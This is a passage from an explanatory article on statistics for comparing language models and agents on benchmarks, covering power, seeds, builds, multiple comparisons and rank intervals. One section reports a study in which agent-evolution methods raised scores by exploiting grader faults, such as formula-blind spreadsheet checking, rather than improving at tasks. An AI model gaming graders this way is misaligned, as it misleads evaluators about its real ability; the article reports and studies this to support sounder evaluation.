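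Comparing separate runs of two models gives slightly stronger evidence. In the running example, all three of the new model's runs beat all three of the baseline's. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those one group has the three highest scores, so equally good models would be separated this completely 10% of the time. A t-test on the same scores gives a similar p-value, 0.09, for a gain of 2 ± 2.5 pp. With four runs each, complete separation would have a p-value of 0.03.

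### Keeping the task-level results

Three runs were enough for significance in the previous section, where the fixed-benchmark interval for the same gain was 2 ± 1.75 pp, because that calculation used the result of every attempt. Six overall scores, three per model, leave only four degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information) for estimating the spread. Three attempts at each of 500 tasks leave two per task, or 1,000 per model, which makes the estimate of run variance precise enough to use the ordinary multiplier of 1.96.

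The population question doesn't require repeated runs. A paired interval would be about ±3.5 percentage points with one run per model, compared with ±2.4 with three.

Task-level results still don't show disturbances that affect a whole run, such as an overloaded server. Comparing the spread they predict between runs with the actual spread of the overall scores can reveal such disturbances. In the example, a run variance of 0.06 predicts a standard deviation of √(0.06/500) = 1.1 pp between runs, which matches the invented scores for both models. With three runs, however, this check can catch only a very large disturbance.

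Fraile-Hernández and Peñas (2025), in *On Measuring Large Language Models Performance with Inferential Statistics*, also recommend keeping the individual answers. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, 30 times on the task of classifying 800 Spanish-language tweets by diplomats according to political narrative. They computed 95% intervals for its F1 score with four standard methods that use only each run's overall score, including the t interval and the percentile bootstrap. Their own method pooled the answers from several runs and drew 800 of them for each replicate.

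To compare the methods, Fraile-Hernández and Peñas created 25,000 artificial runs by choosing, for each tweet, one of the model's 30 recorded answers at random. They measured each interval's coverage, the share of artificial scores it contained. Even with eight runs, the standard intervals' coverage was only 36% to 63%. The new interval's coverage was 100% with as few as three runs, though it dipped to 97% with five. The researchers conclude that the standard methods understate the uncertainty.

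That conclusion doesn't follow, because the standard intervals estimate the model's mean score, while the test counts how many single runs fall inside them. With eight runs, a correct 95% t interval extends about 0.84 standard deviations on each side of the mean and contains, on average, about 54% of new runs. The reported 36% to 63% is therefore roughly what correct intervals would produce. The new interval is wider because every bootstrap replicate contains 800 answers, however many runs are in the pool. Its width reflects how much a single run's score varies on 800 newly chosen tweets, so it doesn't narrow as runs are added.

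The prediction interval for the next run on the same tasks is the mean of the R runs ± t × their standard deviation × √(1 + 1/R). For the new model's three runs, this gives 62 ± 5.5 pp.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Before a study starts, researchers can calculate how many runs they need to detect a gain of a given size. The study's power is the probability of a significant result when such a gain exists, and the usual target is 80%.

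Let σ be the standard deviation of a model's score from run to run, the same for both models, and let n be the number of runs per model. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). It is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gain varies around the true gain Δ, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, Δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

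n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

or about 15.7σ²/Δ². Since Δ enters as a square, detecting half the gain takes four times as many runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula with the smallest, median and largest run-to-run spread that they measured for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. It gives the following numbers of runs per agent:

| True gain | σ = 0.7 pp | σ = 1.5 pp | σ = 1.8 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
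| 1 pp | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 pp | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 pp | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 pp | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter standards require more runs. At the median spread, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine runs at the usual 5% significance level, 14 at 1%, and 20 at 0.1%. Raising the power to 95% while keeping the 5% level takes 15 runs.

With three runs per agent and the median spread, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 percentage points, and a study has about a 37% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. An observed gain must exceed 2.4 points to be significant, so any study that detects the 2-point gain will overstate it.

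The formula treats σ as known. This is reasonable when researchers estimate σ from task-level results, but if they estimate it from the few run scores, they need the larger t multipliers. The nine runs in the table then become ten, and the power of three runs drops from 37% to about 24%. The smallest entries are affected most. At σ = 0.7 pp, a t-test with two runs per agent would detect a 2-point gain only about 36% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take four runs per agent.

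The formula also assumes that run scores are normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this on each of their 12 sets of ten runs and found a significant departure from normality in one (p = 0.016). If the scores in all 12 sets were normally distributed, at least one test would still give p < 0.05 about 46% of the time, so a single departure is unsurprising. The researchers acknowledge that ten runs are too few to detect any but strong departures.

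Potamitis and colleagues used a power analysis to choose their number of runs. They found that it took at least nine runs of a configuration just to establish that its scores varied too much for a reliable comparison at a 5-point difference. They chose 30 runs, which gave a median 95% interval for a score less than 2 percentage points wide.

### What more runs can settle in the running example

The spread in Bjarnason and colleagues' table comes from repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, so its run counts apply to the fixed-benchmark question. For the population question, more runs can reduce the uncertainty only so far. The table below uses the paired variances from the previous section to give the smallest true gain that the running example could detect with 80% power, and the number of tasks needed to detect a 2-point gain for the population question.

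| Runs per model | Smallest detectable gain on these 500 tasks | Smallest detectable gain on tasks of this kind | Tasks needed to detect 2 pp on tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 pp | 4.9 pp | 3,060 |
| 3 | 2.5 pp | 3.5 pp | 1,490 |
| 5 | 1.9 pp | 3.1 pp | 1,180 |
| 10 | 1.4 pp | 2.7 pp | 940 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 pp | 710 |

Five runs would be enough to confirm a 2-point gain on the benchmark's own 500 tasks. For tasks of this kind in general, the smallest detectable gain would stay near 2.4 points even with unlimited runs, because the new model's advantage varies from task to task and 500 tasks is a small sample. Confirming a 2-point gain in general would take about 1,490 tasks with three runs each, or 3,060 tasks with one run each. The second option needs about a third fewer attempts, if that many tasks exist.

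Three runs give 61% power to detect a 2-point gain on the fixed benchmark and 37% power to detect one in the population. A non-significant result from a three-run study is therefore weak evidence against a gain of that size.

### Claims about a method

The calculations so far compare two finished models, but many papers claim that one method of training models or building agents is better than another. Training depends on chance too. A random seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator, can determine the model's initial weights, the order of the training data and the text that the model samples during reinforcement learning. The same method produces a different model with another seed. Running one finished model a hundred times measures that model precisely, but doesn't show how well a model trained with another seed would perform.

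A claim about a method therefore requires researchers to repeat the whole procedure. Call each complete execution a build, whether it trains a model or assembles an agent. Suppose each method has B builds, and each finished product goes through the benchmark M times. If τ is the standard deviation of the finished products' true scores and σ is the run-to-run spread as before, the difference between the two methods' averages has the variance

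2 × (τ² + σ²/M) / B

More runs reduce only the part that contains σ. The variance of a score over tasks and runs has the same structure, with tasks in place of builds.

Suppose the new model in the running example is the baseline retrained with a new method, and τ is 1.5 pp for both methods. With one build each, the two models' true scores would differ by 2 pp or more about 35% of the time even if the methods were equally good. The formula for n also gives the number of builds needed per method, with τ² + σ²/M in place of σ². Even with enough runs per build to make σ²/M negligible, detecting a 2 pp gain takes nine builds per method.

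### Measuring the variation between builds

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the variance for agent evolution, a family of methods that improve an agent without retraining its model. A program proposes changes to the agent's prompt, written skills, memories or scaffold code, tests the changed agent on a set of tasks, and usually keeps the changes that raise its score. A build is one complete series of these rounds.

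The study covered seven methods with up to six models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld, SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks), OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury bulletins) and Terminal-Bench. Each combination got eight builds, except that the four methods that change only text got 16 with the smallest model. Each finished agent then ran 8 or 16 times on tasks that its method had not used. The study contains 1,030 builds and over 2.1 million attempts at test tasks.

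They estimated τ² the same way as the task variance above, by subtracting σ²/M from the variance between the builds' average scores. The result was negative for nine of the 117 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and they reported those as zero.

Both τ, the spread between builds, and σ, the spread between runs of the same build, vary widely. AHE, a method that edits an agent's whole workspace, averaged 54.8% on SpreadsheetBench with GPT-5.4 nano, with a τ of 12.2 pp and a σ of 1.9 pp. Running one such agent eight times would give a standard error of 0.7 pp, yet a second build could easily score 12 points higher or lower. Trace2Skill, which writes a document of skills from records of earlier attempts, had a τ of zero and a σ of 4.1 pp on Terminal-Bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its finished agents were about equally good, but a single run of any of them was unreliable.

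For the typical combination, a score from one build and one run had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In 64% of pairs of configurations on the same model and benchmark, counting the unimproved agents as configurations, the average scores differed by less than the standard deviation of the difference between single builds.

The next table gives the number of builds per method needed for 80% power. The three gaps are the quartiles of the margins that papers in this field report. The last column assumes we run each finished agent enough times that σ becomes negligible.

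| Benchmark | Gap of 1.2 pp, one run per build | Gap of 3.4 pp, one run per build | Gap of 6.6 pp, one run per build | Gap of 3.4 pp, many runs per build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

Extra runs help most on Terminal-Bench because σ accounts for most of the variance there. This is largely because the test set has only 53 tasks. A σ of 3.8 pp on 53 tasks implies a run variance of about 0.08 per task, close to the running example's 0.06. The same agents would have a σ of about 1.2 pp on 500 tasks.

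The best mix of builds and runs depends on their costs. If one build costs as much as four runs over the test set, the formula for the best number of runs per task, applied to builds, gives about five runs per build on Terminal-Bench. Seven builds with five runs each would then be enough to detect a 3.4-point gap, at little more than half the cost of 23 builds with one run each. With so few builds, researchers should again use t multipliers, which raise the required number of builds somewhat.

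All these counts are for a fixed set of 53 test tasks. A claim that one method is better for command-line tasks in general would also have to account for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which more builds cannot reduce.

### Picking the best method from one build each

Zeng and colleagues also simulated a typical results table. For each of the four text-based methods, they drew one build and one run at random, ranked the methods by the resulting scores, and compared this ranking with the one based on all builds and runs. They repeated this 20,000 times for each model and benchmark.

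| Benchmark | Best method correct | Whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 73% | 24% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 67% | 33% |
| OfficeQA | 51% | 29% |
| Terminal-Bench | 33% | 8% |
| Random guess | 25% | 4% |

The Terminal-Bench result needs careful interpretation because the reference ranking is also uncertain. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, three of the four methods averaged 71.9%, 72.7% and 73.5%. By a rough calculation, an average over eight builds with eight runs each has a standard error of about 0.7 pp on this benchmark, so the true order of these three is unclear. When methods differ this little, choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the score. But reporting a winner based on one build per method would be close to guessing.

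Noise also affects the builds, because most of these methods use noisy scores to decide which changes to keep. The researchers created 100 candidate skills and tested how often common selection rules picked the better of two on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. A rule that compared one attempt per task chose correctly 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

They then followed two methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, through eight builds each and re-ran every intermediate agent eight times on the tasks used for selection. By the methods' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 pp by the end. In the repeated runs, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 pp. With a run variance of 0.08, a single pass over the 18 selection tasks has a standard deviation of nearly 7 pp, so keeping the highest of several scores can produce gains as large as those the methods reported by luck alone.

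All builds start from the same agent, so τ, the variation between builds, begins at zero. In each round, some changes are then accepted by luck, and these differ from build to build, which helps explain the variation. By the last round, τ had grown to between 2 and 5 pp, depending on the method and model.

The study covers only methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and its selection tests used a single benchmark. τ may differ for methods that retrain the model, so researchers have to measure it for their own method.

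### Two ways to treat training seeds

Ma and colleagues retrained the model with three seeds for each method and benchmark, and their main intervals include the variation between seeds. Each of their 10,000 bootstrap replicates draws three seeds with replacement and then draws test tasks within each seed. They publish the gain for every seed, so a reader can also compute a t interval from the three gains. That interval accounts for the small number of seeds but not for the choice of tasks.

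| Benchmark | FACTOR's gain with each seed | Average gain | Published bootstrap interval | t interval from three gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +2.20, +2.96, +1.44 | +2.2 pp | +0.8 to +3.8 | +0.3 to +4.1 |
| WebShop | +2.40, +3.43, +1.37 | +2.4 pp | +0.9 to +4.2 | −0.2 to +5.0 |
| ScienceWorld | +4.30, +4.60, +3.70 | +4.2 pp | +2.2 to +6.4 | +3.1 to +5.3 |

On WebShop, where agents shop on a simulated website, the gain is significant by the bootstrap but not by the t interval. The t interval is the safer guide because a bootstrap of three seeds understates how much seeds vary. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the bootstrap interval is wider because it accounts for the choice of tasks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage of their intervals is only approximate with three seeds.

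They reasonably consider the consistent direction of the results their strongest evidence. FACTOR scored higher in all nine comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, one method or the other would win all nine only 0.4% of the time. FACTOR also won all 18 comparisons with two other models. The evidence that FACTOR beats their version of SERL is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of its gain on any one benchmark.

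*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes a larger experiment, with ten seeds per condition. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of ordinary text and synthetic text from another model, and compared several ways of generating the synthetic text. Each bootstrap replicate drew new test examples, the same ones for every method, and averaged the results over all ten seeds. The seeds were not resampled, so the analysis covers uncertainty from the choice of test examples but not from the choice of seeds.

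This procedure estimates whether these particular ten models would still beat the other ten on new test examples, but not whether ten newly trained models would. This matters most on large test sets, where the examples add little uncertainty and variation between seeds may add more. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, plain sampling led contrastive decoding (which favours words that a strong model rates more highly than a weak one) by 72.09% to 71.72%, with a p-value below 0.001. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp, seeds alone would give the difference between two ten-seed averages a standard error of 0.22 pp, and the lead of 0.37 pp would not be significant. A t interval computed from the ten averages for each method, with a multiplier of 2.10, would account for variation between seeds, as would resampling seeds as well as examples.

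The paper's formula for the standard error is also wrong as printed, since it divides the standard deviation of the bootstrap replicates by the square root of their number. That standard deviation is already the standard error, and dividing it would make the error bars shrink as more replicates are run. The published figures don't seem to follow the formula. One of them, ±2.47 on a percentage score with 1,000 replicates, would imply a standard deviation of 78 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

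Even resampling the seeds would miss the variation that comes from generating the data. The ten models in each condition were trained on the same synthetic text, generated by a single model. Text from another model, or a second batch from the same one, might have been more or less useful for training, and the difference would have affected all ten seeds. If a claim is about a way of generating training data, a complete repetition starts with generating new data.

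## Nominal gains, significant gains and real improvements

To decide whether to adopt a new model or keep testing, a reader needs a margin as well as a confidence interval. The margin is the smallest gain that would matter in practice, and a significant gain may fall below it. For example, a company might decide that changing models is worth the effort only for a gain of at least 1 pp.

### Four verdicts

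The table applies a 1 pp margin to the running example and three variations on it. All four use three runs per model and the paired variances from the earlier section on comparing two models.

| Verdict | Tasks | Observed gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant gain | 500 | 5.0 pp | 2.6 to 7.4 pp |
| Unresolved gain | 500 | 2.0 pp | −0.4 to 4.4 pp |
| Gain shown to be negligible | 20,000 | 0.1 pp | −0.3 to 0.5 pp |
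| Significant, but too small to matter | 20,000 | 0.5 pp | 0.1 to 0.9 pp |

The true size of the unresolved gain may be zero or more than twice the observed gain. The negligible gain is also non-significant, but its data rule out any gain or loss as large as 1 pp. Some results fall between these categories, such as an interval from 0.5 to 3 pp, which shows that a gain exists but not that it reaches the margin.

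Evaluators should choose the margin before they see the results, because any interval fits inside a wide enough margin. Showing that a gain is negligible also takes far more data than most benchmarks provide. With 500 tasks and three runs, the interval extends 2.4 pp on each side, so it can't fit inside a 1 pp margin even if the two scores are identical. If the models were equally good, an evaluator would need about 8,000 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within 1 pp.

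Hendriks (2026), in *MetroLLM-Bench*, came close to such a verdict with fewer tasks, because the benchmark's scores give partial credit and vary less. In its 955 tasks, a language model runs a metro ticket kiosk, for example by pricing a journey or finding a way around a closed station. Hendriks gave a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, further training on 600 examples. On the part of the score that a program can check, it was 0.01 points ahead of GPT-5.4 at maximum reasoning effort, with an interval from −0.93 to +0.94. Anyone who had set a margin of 1 point would call that gap negligible. On the combined score, which also includes ratings by a language model, the small model was significantly behind, by 1.11 points.

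### "Not significant" does not mean "no gain"

At the 37% power calculated for the running example, 63% of studies of a true 2 pp gain would find no significant gain, compared with 95% of studies if there were no gain. A non-significant result is therefore only 1.5 times as likely without a gain as with one.

In Hendriks's results, changes of similar size were significant on the full set of tasks but not on a subset. On the 238 tasks not used in training, the further training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.97 points, with an interval from −0.17 to +4.16. On all 955 tasks, it raised the score by 1.72 points, with an interval from +0.72 to +2.74. The same training lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's score by 0.94 points on the 238 tasks, which was not significant, and by 1.09 points on all 955, which was.

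The larger set is weaker evidence in one respect, because the training examples came from the other 717 tasks and the model may have memorized some of them. But the model's gain on those tasks works out to about 1.6 points, slightly less than on the 238 new ones, so memorization probably doesn't explain the result.

### Why significant gains from small studies are too large

When a study has little power, only an unusually lucky result is large enough to be significant, so the gains it detects are exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend calculating the size of this effect when designing a study. They call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error, and the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign the type S error. For the running example, these are the values:

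| True gain | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pp | 7% | 2.9 pp | 13% |
| 1 pp | 13% | 3.0 pp | 2% |
| 2 pp | 37% | 3.3 pp | under 0.1% |
| 3.5 pp | 81% | 3.9 pp | practically none |

Significant estimates from this design average about 3 pp whether the true gain is 0.5, 1 or 2 pp, so their size does little to distinguish these gains. With one run per model instead of three, the power to detect a 2 pp gain falls to 20%, and the significant estimates average 4.5 pp.

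The calculation requires a plausible value for the true gain, and Gelman and Carlin consider finding one the hardest part. It should come from evidence outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Published gains on similar benchmarks also tend to be too large, because researchers are more likely to publish gains that look good. A large repeat evaluation by someone else is better evidence.

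### Picking the best result

Luck also inflates a score when researchers run a model several times and report the best run. If the runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 pp, the best of three is on average 1.3 pp above the model's true score, the best of five 1.7 pp, and the best of ten 2.3 pp. Comparing the new model's best run with the baseline's average makes this luck look like a gain.

Taking the best of three runs for both models removes the bias if their spreads are equal, but the result is noisier than an average. The best of three has a standard deviation of 1.1 pp, and the average of the three has 0.9 pp.

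The same thing happens when a team tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. If the prompts are equally good and each gets one run, the winner's score will again be about 2.3 pp too high. Rerunning the winning prompt gives an estimate without that luck. Only a test on new tasks will show whether the prompt also happens to suit these particular tasks.

Hendriks acknowledges this problem in the *MetroLLM-Bench* ranking. Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.5 under the benchmark's standard settings, 91.2 with a higher output limit, and 92.2 when it also used its developer's recommended sampling settings. The ranking uses the last score. Much of the improvement is probably real, since the model had been reaching the output limit before it finished its answers. But Hendriks used the same tasks to choose the top three models' settings and to rank them, and doesn't estimate how much this raised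 their scores.

### Several comparisons at once

If two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. On average, half of the false positives favour the baseline, so the chance of at least one favouring the new model is about 22%.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Sture Holm's procedure gives the same protection and detects at least as many real differences. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with

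0.05 / (K − k + 1)

The smallest p-value must therefore be at most 0.05/K, the next at most 0.05/(K − 1), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value that is too large and treats it and all the remaining ones as non-significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even if the tests are dependent.

In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to write sentences together with their grammatical structure with a model trained on plain text. Their best structured model averaged 55.88% on 11 multiple-choice benchmarks, and the plain-text model averaged 53.20%. The structured model's lead was statistically significant on five of the 11 benchmarks before any correction for multiple comparisons.

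| Benchmark | Gain | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 8.90 pp | below 0.001 | 0.0045 | Yes |
| WinoGrande | 5.21 pp | below 0.001 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.91 pp | below 0.001 | 0.0056 | Yes |
| HellaSwag | 1.98 pp | below 0.001 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| MMLU | 0.97 pp | 0.009 | 0.0071 | No |
| Six others | 0.70 to 2.20 pp | 0.17 or more | Procedure has stopped | No |

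The number of significant results depends on which tests the analyst counts together. Wang and colleagues published 33 tests covering three pairs of models, and 13 had a p-value below 0.05. Applying Holm's procedure to all 33 would leave six. Wang and colleagues describe the tests as exploratory and use the 5% level only descriptively, which is reasonable as long as no main claim depends on a single borderline result. A researcher who names one main comparison before the study doesn't need to correct it for the others.

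### Rank intervals

A leaderboard compares many models at once and usually prints a single rank for each. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, replace this with a range of ranks that the data allow. For each model, they run a paired test against every other model, correct the p-values with Holm's procedure, and count the significant differences. If rank 1 is the best, then

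- the best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better
- the worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

Suppose the third-ranked of five models is significantly worse than the first and significantly better than the last. Its rank interval is then 2 to 4.

They applied the method to 45 models, including some from mid-2025, on Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with an interval containing only rank 1. OpenAI's o3 ranked second, with an interval from 2 to 7, and Kimi K2 ranked 11th, with an interval from 9 to 20. About half of the intervals were identical to the ones Arena publishes, and the others were wider.

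Bootstrapping the whole ranking and taking the middle 95% of each model's ranks can give intervals that are too narrow when some models are equally good. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations of this case, these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their own method. Neuhof and Benjamini treat equally good models as sharing a range of ranks, and an interval has to contain the whole range. If ten models are equally good, the one that happened to score highest will rarely come last in a resample, so its bootstrap interval omits ranks that it should include. Zhou and colleagues bootstrapped their rank intervals for LeetCode, so these may be too narrow for models that are nearly tied.

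A model's rank also depends on the subject. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated separate rank intervals for 15 older models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the intervals overlapped almost completely, and no ranking was possible. To predict a model's rank on a new subject, Neuhof and Benjamini build a range from a low value among the lower ends of its intervals across subjects and a high value among the upper ends. Adding subjects doesn't narrow this range, because it describes how much the rank varies between subjects. A model that is best on average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular field. In a separate abstract, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, they also write that anyone identifying the top models must consider this variation.

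### How papers report their gains

The survey by Zeng and colleagues shows that little of this reaches published results on agent evolution, the methods from the previous section that improve an agent without retraining its model. They examined the main results tables of nine papers, which contained 171 results in which the proposed method had a competitor. The method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 pp, and the middle half of the leads ran from 1.2 to 6.6 pp.

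None of the 171 results came with an error bar or any other estimate of variance. Only six were averages over more than one build, all from one paper that used three seeds. Most of the other papers gave a single score without saying how many builds or runs it came from.

A lead of 3.4 pp would usually not be significant under these conditions. With the standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.1 pp that Zeng and colleagues measured for single scores, its p-value would be roughly 0.16 to 0.56. Many of the proposed methods may still be better than their competitors, but a reader can't tell which from these tables. The competitors' scores are also uncertain. In 15 results, from four of the papers, the strongest competitor did no better than the agent without any improvement.

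Other papers report their own gains as unresolved. Hendriks states that the 238 new tasks are too few to establish any of the paper's main pairwise differences, and relies instead on the larger set and the consistent direction of the differences across training seeds. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the two significant results on the larger set would also remain significant after a Holm correction for the paper's four main comparisons. Hendriks still writes in the abstract that the small model "exceeds" two versions of GPT-5.6, by 0.7 and 1.3 points on those 238 tasks, but both leads are nominal given this much uncertainty.

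Wang and colleagues compared their structured model with a control model trained on text containing meaningless "pause" tokens. The structured model processes more tokens than the plain one, and the pause tokens gave the control a similar amount of extra computation. The structured model averaged 55.88% and the control 55.80%. When they resampled the 11 benchmarks 10,000 times, the structured model came first in 52% of resamples and the control in 42%. Without BoolQ, the control came first in 67% and the structured model in 27%. They conclude that the structured model no longer has a clear advantage at this size.

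These shares aren't the probabilities that each model is better. They also leave out variation in training, because the researchers trained only one model of each type. But they give readers a much better idea of how uncertain the ranking is than two averages 0.08 pp apart.

### A worked case: GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They reported that scores varied noticeably between sets of variants and that every model did worse when only the numbers changed. They took this as evidence against genuine mathematical reasoning in the models. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, uses the paper as a case study in basic statistical analysis.

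The running example's methods show why such an analysis matters. Consider an invented model that solves 80 of the 100 original problems and averages 77% on the variants. Suppose that its results on two variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.74, the value Qiu measured for a small mathematics model. A set of 100 problems, with one variant of each template, then has a standard deviation of

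√(0.80 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.74)/100) = 2.0 pp

Across 50 such sets, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 pp between the best and worst scores. A gap of that size is therefore not evidence of a weakness specific to the model's reasoning.

The 3-point drop for one model is also weak evidence that the original problems are easier than their variants. There is only one set of 100 original problems, and if they are no easier than the variants, the score on them has the same 2.0 pp standard deviation. The variants' average adds hardly any uncertainty, so the interval for the drop is about 3 ± 4 pp, which includes zero.

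A drop for every model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all answered the same 100 original problems and tend to fail on the same ones. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than their variants, all the scores would fall together. Even a statistically significant drop would not establish the cause, because the variants tend to contain larger numbers than the originals. The drop could reflect harder arithmetic rather than a failure to understand the problem.

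### Significant gains that are not improvements

A significance test can rule out only chance as an explanation for a gain. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains from agent evolution on 12 benchmarks and found that many came from faults in the grading. An agent can score higher by adapting its answers to these faults without getting better at the tasks.

On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader read workbooks without recalculating their formulas, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. Agent evolution raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 33.5% to 64.6%. The original agent scored 62.5% when the researchers added one rule to its instructions, telling it to write computed values into the cells instead of formulas. With a grader that recalculated formulas, the original agent scored 58.0% and the evolved one 64.7%.

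| Benchmark | Model | Fault in the grading or questions | Gain from evolution | Gain from one added rule | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 nano | Formulas count as empty cells | +31.1 pp | +29.0 pp | +6.7 pp |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Only a bare integer counts as an answer | +39.5 pp | +57.8 pp | +2.5 pp |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | An option saying that a stronger result holds is correct whenever it appears | +36.8 pp | +9.7 pp | −1.2 pp |
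| HotpotQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Correct answers in other words count as wrong | +13.6 pp | +9.7 pp | +7.6 pp |

Among gains above 3 pp, adding a single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. On benchmarks where the researchers could repair the evaluation, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 pp. Better statistics would not have revealed the problem, because a fault that affects most tasks in every run produces a large, consistent difference, which is strong evidence in a significance test. For example, the SpreadsheetBench gain was 31 pp on 281 tasks, so its interval would extend at most about 8 pp either way and would exclude zero.

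Running the evolution methods again with repaired grading did not bring the large gains back. On SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA, all but one of the new gains were at most 1.9 pp. The exception was a gain of 5.8 pp, where the agents had learned to avoid spreadsheet functions that the new grading software didn't support.

Some gains did not come from faults. On HotpotQA, 5 to 8 percentage points of the gain remained after the repair because the agents had become better at finding the relevant documents, and the researchers found no fault in four of the 12 benchmarks. Their repairs are weaker on three benchmarks, where two of the three models under test also judged whether an answer had the right meaning. The results on SpreadsheetBench don't depend on such judges and show the same pattern.

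### The dispute over thresholds

Some statisticians would stop calling results "significant". In its 2016 statement, the American Statistical Association advised against basing scientific conclusions or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. McShane, Gal and colleagues (2019) went further in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, proposing to treat the p-value as one continuous piece of evidence among others, such as data quality, the plausibility of the explanation, and the costs and benefits of acting on the result.

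Andrew Gelman, one of the co-authors, had already objected to power calculations because they are defined in terms of significance. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (Gelman, 2016), a reply to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, he calls significance a bad way to summarise data. He adds that the same objection applies to the type S and type M calculations, which are only "a step forward".

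Critics object to cutoffs like the one in the running example. With three runs, a gain of 2.5 pp is significant and a gain of 2.3 pp is not, although the evidence for the two is almost the same. Publishing only significant gains also causes the exaggeration described above. If every study of a true 2 pp gain were published, the estimates would average 2 pp instead of 3.3 pp.

Defenders of thresholds worry more about what researchers do without them. John Ioannidis argued in 2019 that rules fixed before the data arrive protect against bias, because researchers who can judge each result afterwards will tend to find what they hoped for. In a benchmark evaluation, a team that sees its results first can choose among several prompts, scores, subsets of tasks and baselines, and then justify its choice. Some decisions also need a yes or no, such as whether a safety team should release a new version.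 A rule such as "release only if the interval excludes a rise of more than 1 pp in harmful answers" is hard to bend once the results are in.

The two positions conflict less for benchmarks than they seem to. Critics object mainly to reducing a result to one word, and publishing the estimate with its interval avoids that. Defenders worry mainly about the freedom to choose after seeing the data, which researchers can limit by writing down the main comparison, the analysis and the margin in advance. The 5% level has no special status, and a decision rule should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be. None of the surveyed results in agent evolution had an error bar, so publishing any interval matters more there than the choice of threshold.

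### What a paper should report

- The difference between the two models with its confidence interval, the method that produced it, and whether it concerns these tasks or tasks of this kind.
- The number of tasks, sources, runs and builds, and whether each ± value is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. For a claim about a method, Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing both the spread between runs and the spread between builds.
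- The main comparison and the smallest gain that matters, both chosen before the evaluation.
- How many prompts, settings and model versions the researchers tried, which tasks they used to choose among them, and how many comparisons they tested.
- The prompt, scaffold, resource limits and grader for both models, with any tasks left out and the reason.
- A check of what produced a large gain, including a sample of answers that the grader marked wrong for the baseline and right for the new model.
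- The result of every attempt at every task, so that others can repeat the analysis or use a better one.
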